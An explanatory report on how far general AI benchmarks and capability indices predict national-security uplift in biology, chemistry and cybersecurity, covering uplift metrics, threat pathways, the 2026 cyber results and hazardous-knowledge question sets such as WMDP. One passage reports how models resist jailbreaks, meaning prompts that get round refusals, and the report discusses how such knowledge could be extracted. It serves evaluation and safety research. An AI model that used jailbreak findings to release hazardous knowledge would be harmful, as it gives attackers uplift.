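# General capability benchmarks and the detection of national-security uplift

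## What general benchmarks measure and what "uplift" means

A general capability benchmark is a test, or an index of many tests, that scores an AI model on broad tasks such as mathematics, science questions and coding. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and journalists, investors and officials use them to rank models. Test writers do not choose the tasks with any threat in mind.

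Security agencies and the safety teams inside AI companies focus more narrowly on whether a model makes it materially easier for an adversary to do a specific harm, such as producing a pathogen or disabling part of a power grid. They call this help uplift, meaning the change in what a given actor can accomplish with a model, compared with the same actor using other available tools. Benchmark scores are somewhat related to uplift, since a model that knows no biology will not help anyone with biology. But they measure a model working alone, so they don't directly measure how much more a person could do with its help.

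### How a benchmark produces a score

To build a benchmark, researchers write or collect questions whose answers they know. They then run a model on every question and report the share it gets right. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, work this way. Coding benchmarks usually run the model's program through automatic checks instead of using an answer key. When answers are free text, a human expert or a second AI model grades them against a rubric, and the second model can introduce errors. A domain benchmark uses the same methods but covers only one security-relevant field, such as virology or network intrusion.

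Benchmark scores rarely span the full range from 0% to 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on four-option multiple choice, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The questions are also only a sample of the possible ones. A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly plus or minus six points if the questions are treated as independent draws. To account for this uncertainty, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, ran 22 models on three popular benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). They used a regression to estimate how hard each question was and how accurate each model would be across the wider pool of possible questions.

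The mix of easy and hard questions determines which models a benchmark can tell apart. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a set of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models finely near that level of difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. If the difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a long range of ability, but it has few questions at each level, so its measurements are noisy.

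A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. A benchmark can also be so hard that it can't distinguish between weaker models. For example, GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

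Benchmarks remain popular because they are cheap and quick to run. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks saturate too fast to track progress over many years, and two models can be compared directly only if someone has run both on the same test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address both problems. The index puts scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

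The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has one capability number, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how quickly the score moves around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* there is a comparison of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

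| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points between a 20% and an 80% score | about 35 | about 13 |

A fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. It can compare the difficulties of different benchmarks because some models have scores on several of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, a little under a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number, and publishes the average of those values with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment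 to a common scale.

The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, and every other value is relative to those two.

The index measures something real. Ho and colleagues compared it with a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Their capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The estimated capability of frontier models also rises in a nearly straight line over time, even though release dates weren't used in the fit.

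Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability does not reduce to one number and write that they chose one for simplicity. The errors of the fit show some of the differences between models that a single number misses. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

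For security purposes, the choice of benchmarks matters more than the formula that combines them. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Domain-specific ECI* that the general index uses almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and it had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber index. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would still not show how much a model helps a person, because the index is fitted only to models' scores. No term in the equation represents the person or what they could have done without the model.

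### Uplift as a comparison

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the extra harm a person can do with a frontier model beyond what search engines, published documents and ordinary software would allow. It recommends measuring uplift with at least three experimental conditions: people attempt a task with ordinary resources such as web search, the model attempts it alone, and people attempt it with the model. The model-only condition is meant to show whether people using the model contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

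Write p₀ for the probability that an actor succeeds with other available tools and p₁ for the probability with the model as well. There are three usual ways to express the change:

- absolute difference = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Uplift can be reported as an absolute difference, a risk ratio or an odds ratio, and the same result can look very different depending on which is used. If a model raises one group's success rate from 1% to 5% and another's from 50% to 54%, the absolute difference is four percentage points for both groups. The risk ratio is 5 for the weaker group and 1.08 for the stronger one, and the odds ratios are about 5.2 and 1.17.

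The absolute difference is the right measure for counting consequences, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional successes. The risk ratio shows how much an actor's chance of success has changed relative to their baseline, but the baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. Someone who already succeeds half the time can at most double their success rate. The odds ratio has no such ceiling and comes directly from logistic regression, a common way of analysing trials, but it is easy to misread. A rise from 50% to 90% gives an odds ratio of 9, although the actor is only 1.8 times as likely to succeed.

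Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison between studies with different outcome measures. That argument holds for success rates and completion counts but is weaker for quality ratings, because the ratio then depends on where the scale's designers chose to put zero.

The ratio also becomes infinite when the baseline is zero, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has given someone an ability they lacked entirely. In a small trial, a baseline of zero can occur by chance. If none of 20 people succeed without the model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Vaccaro and colleagues are more convincing when they ask for trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and for equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. A result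 of "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial had too few participants to detect one.

### Marginal risk

Uplift is measured against the other tools available, and those tools improve over time. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft of voluntary guidance for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (part of NIST, and now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). A dual-use foundation model here is a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. The draft addresses changing comparison tools through the concept of marginal risk. It covers "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces" and advises developers to assess that risk against the alternatives an attacker already has, including existing models and other digital tools.

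Suppose a novice would succeed at some task 2% of the time with a search engine, 10% of the time with a model that anyone can already download, and 11% of the time with a new model. The new model adds nine percentage points over the search engine, but only one over what is already available. The smaller figure is the right one for deciding what this release changes. But ten releases in a row could each add one point and look negligible, while together they raised the novice's success rate from 2% to 12%. Anyone tracking the total danger therefore has to keep the original baseline as well as the current one.

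Marginal risk is also broader than uplift. The institute defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its magnitude, so an assessment has to include how many actors might try, how often, how much damage a success would do, and what defences they would face. A model could raise risk without improving anyone's success rate, for instance by making a project look manageable to people who would otherwise never have started. An expert team with a good laboratory, on the other hand, may gain almost nothing from a model because it was likely to succeed without one.

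### The threat pathway

According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, serious harms usually result from a chain of tasks, and a model's capabilities help with only some of them because many also require equipment, materials or a means of distribution. A threat pathway is the sequence of stages an actor must complete to cause a specified harm. The bottleneck is the stage where a given actor is most likely to fail, and it can differ between actors.

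Suppose an actor must complete planning, acquisition and production. Without a model, the actor's probabilities of success at these stages are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Model A raises the probabilities for planning and acquisition to 1 but doesn't change the one for production. Model B only raises the probability for production, to 0.3.

| | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Average of the stages | Chance of completing all three |
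|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.081 |
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.243 |

A and B would tie on a test that averaged the three stages, but B provides far more uplift. A raises the actor's chance of overall success by 0.019, which is a risk ratio of 1.23 and an odds ratio of 1.26. B raises it by 0.162, a risk ratio of 3 and an odds ratio of 3.6.

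This is because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. An improvement at one stage raises the overall chance by the size of that improvement times the product of the other stages' chances. That product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for production and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for planning, so the same improvement raises the overall chance nine times as much in production as in planning, whereas an average gives every stage the same weight.

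If evaluators measure the stages separately, say on different groups of volunteers, multiplying the three probabilities assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the others. That assumption will often be wrong, because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the next. It is unnecessary if each probability refers to actors who have completed the earlier stages.

At one extreme, everyone capable of production is also capable of planning and acquisition. The baseline is then 0.1 rather than 0.081, and Model A adds nothing, while Model B still triples the chance, to 0.3. At the other extreme, the stage failures overlap as little as possible. The baseline is then 0, and A and B each raise it to 0.1. The ranking of the two models therefore depends partly on how much the skills overlap in the same people. In every case, the chance of completing the whole pathway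 cannot exceed the chance of completing the stage least likely to succeed.

Real pathways differ from the arithmetic in other ways. An actor who can afford ten independent attempts at production, each with a 10% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so a model can relieve a bottleneck just by making attempts cheaper. Better planning might also make production easier, which would give A an effect the table leaves out.

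### What a test result can support

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, to 56 AI benchmarks. Tests of the same concept should give similar results across models (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is a concern for safety benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence that scores on these benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable in general. A biosecurity test with the same flaw would be another measure of general capability.

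Written tests are especially poor at measuring tacit knowledge, the practical skill or judgment that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists it among the technical barriers to making biological and chemical agents. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model's perfect score on questions about a procedure doesn't show whether a novice could carry it out with the model's help.

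Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. A poor result may reflect a weak model, a careless set-up, or a model that refused to answer. The institute advises evaluators to elicit the best performance they can, and to allow for the gap when interpreting results if an attacker could put in more effort than they did. General indices control elicitation loosely. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they took from outside sources generally did not come from a uniform set-up.

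Evaluators cannot safely or lawfully carry out the harm itself, so they rely on proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require similar skills. In biology, a proxy task might use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. For network attacks, it might use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that people can attack without damaging real systems. Some pathways to harm also involve operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as substations and pumps. A proxy for those has to reproduce how the equipment behaves as well as the network around it.

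What a proxy can establish depends on its difficulty relative to the real task. Failure on a clearly easier task, despite good elicitation, is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability (rule-out evidence). The institute has this use in mind when it suggests starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more resource-intensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Evidence that a model has the capability (rule-in evidence) requires success under realistic conditions at something about as demanding as the real task, so passing an easy test provides neither kind of evidence.

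As a benchmark saturates, it therefore first becomes less useful for ruling out dangerous capability. By early 2025 the institute was warning that, for many chemical and biological risks, tasks simpler than the misuse itself had limited value, because leading models often matched human experts on them.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose calibrating public benchmarks against human trials. They would run trials on some models, fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and use it to estimate uplift for the next model without a new trial. In the three-stage example, models A and B have the same average, so a regression on that average would predict the same uplift for both. To distinguish them, the regression would need at least one benchmark that tracks the bottleneck.

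## How well general scores predict capability in security domains

General benchmark scores are a reasonable first guess at how a model will perform in a security field, and they are available for almost every new model. Domain scores are less complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including some numbers that had to be read off other organisations' graphs.

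General scores correlate strongly with scores in many specific domains. If the correlation were close enough, a security agency could estimate the danger from general scores instead of running specialised tests.

### Correlations between general and domain scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely general capability tracks a long list of other properties. They suspected that many AI safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability, which would let a company pass off a more capable model as a safer one. To test this, they needed a single score for general capability.

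They took 12 benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and recorded how 26 chat models did on each. This gave a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominated just because its scores were widely spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave each benchmark j a weight wⱼ. It picks the weights (with the sum of their squares fixed at 1) that make the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model. That total is the capability score:

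capability score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% when the rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the average correlation between their general benchmarks was 67.5%.

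One of the tests was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which uses questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge an attacker could use. Because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, a model's WMDP score fell as it got more questions right.

| WMDP field | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
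| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Models with higher general capability scores also scored higher on hazardous knowledge, and this correlation was stronger than is typical between two general benchmarks. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicted how the models ranked on hazardous knowledge about as well as the capability score did.

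These results describe the models of early 2024. Llama 3 70B, which was near the top of the capability ranking, now scores about 123 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 40 points below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Applying the correlations to current models therefore means extrapolating far beyond the range in which Ren and colleagues observed them.

Newer work also relies on a common factor. Epoch AI reports that its index predicts benchmark results well. Anthropic has built a version of the same index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Neither index is a strong test of whether one factor is enough, because the method assumes a single factor.

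Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four general measures of progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On three of the measures, progress became roughly two to three times as fast. On the fourth, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, meaning that no change of pace was detected. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. But the analysts also suggest that the difference may be real, because the three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have trained models intensively.

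If they are right, general scores should predict some security skills better than others. A computer can check whether a program exploits a software flaw, just as it can check an answer to a coding problem, but it can't check whether a novice has been taught good laboratory technique. Ren and colleagues report almost the same figures for biology and cybersecurity, but this is weak evidence against the idea because WMDP tests both fields with written questions.

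### From a ranking of models to a level of risk

A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. Suppose four models have index values of 130, 140, 150 and 160 in two imaginary worlds that differ in how often a novice completes some harmful task with each model's help.

| Index value | Success rate, world 1 | Success rate, world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 140 | 0.2% | 10% |
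| 150 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 160 | 0.4% | 60% |

The correlation between index value and success rate is 100% in both worlds. An official who knew only the correlation and the index values could rank the models by danger, but couldn't tell whether the best one was nearly useless to a novice or made success more likely than not. Someone would have to measure the success rate directly for at least some of the models to find out. Even then, predicting the next model's rate requires knowing the shape of the curve, which may be flat for a long stretch and then climb steeply once models can handle the bottleneck.

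Real correlations are also well short of 100%. If the 87.5% figure for biology is treated as an ordinary linear correlation r, knowing a model's general score reduces the typical error in guessing its biology score to √(1 − r²), or 48%, of what it would otherwise be.

The prediction gets worse among models of similar ability, which are the ones that decision-makers usually have to compare. Ren and colleagues covered everything from a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to models more than a hundred times that size. A correlation over such a wide range owes a lot to the gap between weak and strong models. Let k be the spread of general scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of the spread in the full sample. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation within the narrower group is

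r′ = rk / √(r²k² + 1 − r²)

In a group whose scores are a quarter as spread out, a correlation of r = 0.875 falls to r′ = 0.41. General scores would then be a poor guide to which leading model knows the most about biology, even though they separate leading models from weak ones very well.

Developers can also deliberately weaken the relationship between general scores and capability in security domains by removing hazardous knowledge from a model. WMDP exists partly to measure how well this removal works. Removal is only worth attempting if the model can keep most of its other abilities, so two models with the same general score may differ a great deal in a field where only one developer removed knowledge.

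An attacker also has to get the model to cooperate. Ren and colleagues tested models against three sets of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and found that resistance had correlations of between −28% and −43% with general capability. More capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting, but the relationship was weak. A general score therefore gives little indication of how much of a model's knowledge a determined user could extract.

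The WMDP results support Ren and colleagues' statement that more advanced models are more likely to have knowledge that someone could misuse. Ren and colleagues also conclude that the potential for weaponisation "increases significantly" as models become more capable. The results do not establish this broader claim, because a correlation between two sets of model scores cannot show whether the knowledge gives anyone uplift.

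### The cyber results of spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Both models did unusually well on cyber tests, and their results can be used to test whether this performance could have been predicted from a general index.

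Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record on its index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. The actual increase from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 12.5 points in ten months, or about 15 points a year. The public index shows no sign of a jump in spring 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. From a model's successes and failures, AISI estimates the longest task the model would complete 80% of the time, called its time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the time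 horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated break.

Much of the contrast between the capability index's steady line and the time horizon's accelerating curve comes from the scales of the two charts. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimate tracks the logarithm of task length. If that holds, an index that rises in a straight line should go with a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. At 14 index points a year and one doubling every 4.7 months, each doubling corresponds to about 5.5 points, so the two trends are consistent.

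Progress on the general index also sped up after late 2024, the period AISI's 4.7-month figure covers. Scores rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year for reasoning models.

The fairest comparison of general and cyber ability for the two April 2026 models uses one method for both. Epoch AI applied a modified form of its index to the cyber benchmarks it had gathered, and expressed each model's result as a number of months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025. Dividing a model's distance from the general trend line by the line's slope, about 1.2 points a month, puts the general results in the same unit. The ranges below are 90% intervals. For the general index, they reflect uncertainty about the model's score but not about the trend line.

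| | General index | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 month behind (3 behind to 1 ahead) | 3 months ahead (1 to 5) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 month ahead (1 behind to 4 ahead) | no separate value |
| Claude Mythos Preview | no public value | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) |

The evidence that GPT-5.5's cyber and general results diverge is weak. The standard version did somewhat better on cyber tasks than on general ones, but the two intervals just touch, and the Pro version's general result overlaps most of the cyber range.

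Mythos Preview had a much larger lead in cyber, but the public general index does not include it. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's own version of the index, which the company used to test whether its models were improving faster than before. Anthropic split its record of leading models at a chosen date and divided the slope after that date by the slope before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date, so Anthropic's general measure did start rising faster at Mythos Preview.

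It is unclear how much weight that bend deserves. The latest of the three split dates falls at the model just before Mythos Preview, so the slope after it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's value. That value is uncertain because few benchmarks are difficult enough to measure it precisely, and Anthropic warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower it. Most of the benchmarks are also internal, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Still, part of Mythos Preview's cyber lead probably came from a broader improvement that the public index could not have registered, so it would be wrong to cite the model as ordinary in general and exceptional only in cyber.

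AISI's cyber suite supports the claim that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above the trend, but its tasks aren't hard enough to show how far above. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps that limit because without it the models succeed so often that no time horizon can be calculated.

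AISI also describes the suite as narrow. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained set-ups, which is only part of a real attack. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. Removing any one model from the earlier fit leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on a single result, but the extra speed in April depends on two. AISI also saw the same improvement in a different format, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The Epoch cyber index is weaker corroboration than it appears because its benchmarks include AISI's own exercises.

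METR, a non-profit research group, estimates time horizons for software engineering tasks, which overlap with cyber skills but are broader. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, and 4 months when it added Mythos Preview. METR's figures alone would have given a good idea of the long-run pace in cyber. The shorter doubling time also implies that Mythos Preview was above METR's trend, but not by how much, because one extra model barely moves a line fitted over a year and a half. In any case, software engineering is much closer to cyber than most of what goes into a general index.

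Epoch AI explains that some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 on cyber benchmarks. The version that partners received in April was much better. Epoch AI also notes that several benchmarks used to compare the April version with GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, so they hardly showed the difference between the models. Newer and harder tests made it visible. A model's name is therefore not enough to match a general score with a domain score, because the two scores may come from different versions.

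Even the cyber index mostly measures how well a model can exploit already identified flaws. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI considers the size of the advance in that skill unclear. Organisations reported many more serious vulnerabilities in April and May 2026 than in the previous year, but the companies with access to Mythos Preview were also spending much more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. When maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, tried the model, it found one minor flaw.

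The public data make a real divergence likely for Mythos Preview, though its size is uncertain and some of the gain was general. If a seven-month lead carried over to AISI's measure, the model could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as expected, at one doubling every 4.7 months. The ends of the interval, 3 and 13 months, give factors of 1.6 and 6.8. A defender who relied on the general trend would then have underestimated the model's skill. Even a more exact figure would be weak evidence about whether the model could successfully attack well-defended organisations, a question AISI explicitly leaves open.

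### Systems without a general score

Mythos Preview was missing from the public general index because few people had access to it. Some systems can never be included. A genome language model, for example, learns from DNA roughly as a chat model learns from text. It learns which sequences of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, tend to follow one another, and can then generate new sequences. It can't read a question in English, so it has no score on MMLU or any other benchmark in the index.

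In *Science*, King and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University and the Arc Institute describe using a family of such models, called Evo, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI creates 16 new viruses that never existed in nature*, the researchers built and tested 285 designs, and 16 produced viruses that could infect bacteria and reproduce. The viruses may have medical uses because they can kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

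Designing a whole genome is considerably harder than designing a gene, because the genes have to work together and a change in one can upset others. Scientific American quoted a statement from Brian Hie, one of the paper's authors, saying that the model wrote each genome "end-to-end in a single left-to-right pass". The team didn't assemble the designs from separately generated parts.

Critics have good reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers had fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on genomes closely related to the viruses they wanted. All of the generated genomes were more than 90% similar to those of known phages, so the models produced variants of a well-understood family of viruses rather than a new kind of organism. The work also depended on experts who could choose the target, build DNA to order and recognise a working virus. A novice with the same software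 would have had sequences but no way to use them. Phages are also small viruses that pose no danger to people, so success with them doesn't establish that the method would work for viruses that infect humans or other animals.

All of this is persuasive evidence about how dangerous the models are, but it doesn't show that general scores predict capability. A ranking of chat models could not have predicted the achievement, whether it was modest or remarkable. Ren and colleagues' correlations for hazardous knowledge can't be applied here either, because they come from chat models answering written questions, and a strong correlation among chat models isn't evidence about a different type of system.

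The models needed fine-tuning to produce working viruses, which shows that a team with suitable data can give a specialised model a skill that the released version lacked. Scientific American notes that the model is open-source and that others have already fine-tuned it for different tasks. A test of the released version would therefore miss what a capable group could make it do.

Because the work depends on experts, any uplift would go to people who already have a laboratory and the skill to use it, rather than to the actor in most discussions of chatbots. These people don't lack basic instruction, but their bottleneck may be finding a design that works. A success rate of 16 in 285, or 5.6%, is useful to anyone who can test designs in bulk. If designs succeed or fail independently, 52 tests give a 95% chance of at least one working virus. Independence is doubtful, since related designs probably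 share flaws, but the calculation shows why a low rate can be enough for a well-equipped team, even though it is of little use to someone who can test only one or two designs.

The result still does not measure uplift, because it lacks a baseline. Scientists have synthesised viruses for decades by copying and editing natural genomes, so the baseline for an expert team is well above zero. A fair trial would have one group of specialists alter phage genomes by established methods and another use the model, with both aiming for genomes equally different from natural ones. If both groups did about as well, the model would have added little beyond convenience.

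Genome models are one example of a wider class of specialised systems. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy focuses too much on large language models and the computing power that goes into them, and overlooks smaller systems built for one task. They note that the Ukrainian military uses modest hardware to run models with only millions of parameters, around a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models have. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training software to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. These examples show that a system can have military value without broad ability. They are less informative about terrorism or crime, because an army brings weapons, trained staff and an organisation. The existence of a dataset does not show how well a system trained on it would work in combat.

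Chat models could become relevant again by making specialised tools easier to use. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design. The user would then get designs from the genome model and guidance from the chat model, but would still have to do the laboratory work. A general benchmark could test at most the chat model's part.

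## Biology and chemistry question sets

AI developers use biology and chemistry question sets to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological safety tests (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, 2025). Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

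Developers used three public benchmarks most often. WMDP covers textbook-style hazardous knowledge, LAB-Bench covers general research tasks, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory troubleshooting.

### How the questions were made

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge, with 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues created it because developers' own tests were private and each covered only a few routes to harm. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version that later evaluators use has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. Specialists first described how an attack might proceed, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

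A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to a dangerous step, is close to it, or forms part of it. They limited the material on releasing an agent, and they say most of the material on building one is information that a person with little skill could find online.

WMDP was also meant to support research on unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method that lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving MMLU scores. Ho and Berg suspect that the goal of supporting unlearning research explains why many of WMDP's questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work.

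FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, built LAB-Bench to find out whether a model would make a useful research assistant, with no threat in mind. FutureHouse's paper *LAB-Bench* describes 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, which include searching the literature, reading figures and tables, manipulating DNA sequences and working with protocols (the written instructions for an experiment). The hardest category has 41 multi-step problems on cloning DNA that should each take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

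The protocol questions, called ProtocolQA, test whether models can find errors that the question writers inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the mistakes people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the VCT with the Center for AI Safety to bring testing closer to practical work. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 questions, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary from the team behind the test. Many include an image and draw on problems the virologists had faced in their own experiments. The team tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. The test covers methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but leaves out general molecular biology and anything overtly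 hazardous.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities. This score isn't directly comparable to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP, because the VCT requires test-takers to select every correct option and no incorrect one. With five options there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess would be right only about 3% of the time.

A question in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) gives the model a lot of help, because a virologist has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and written them down clearly. A novice might miss the problem altogether or describe it badly.

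### How quickly models passed the experts

AI Frontiers reports that human experts score 60% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with about 87% for OpenAI's o1. On the chemistry questions, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 43.3% for experts and 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest-scoring model tested. Two small models with about eight billion parameters each also outscored the experts, at 53.2% and 54.7%.

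The chemistry result is a warning about what "above expert level" means. If test-takers guess at random whenever they don't know an answer, a score s on a four-option test corresponds to knowing a share

(s − 0.25) / 0.75

of the answers. The experts would then have known about 24%, the weaker small model 38% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%. A model that fits on a laptop is unlikely to be a better chemist than the experts. More probably, the questions range over many subfields and reward broad recall, while a chemist knows a few of those subfields in depth.

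WMDP's biology questions no longer distinguish between strong models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. Both scores are within a point of that of o1, an older model. The same models differ slightly more on the chemistry questions, scoring 76.5% and 73.3%, but with only 408 questions the margins are over four points and the difference could be chance.

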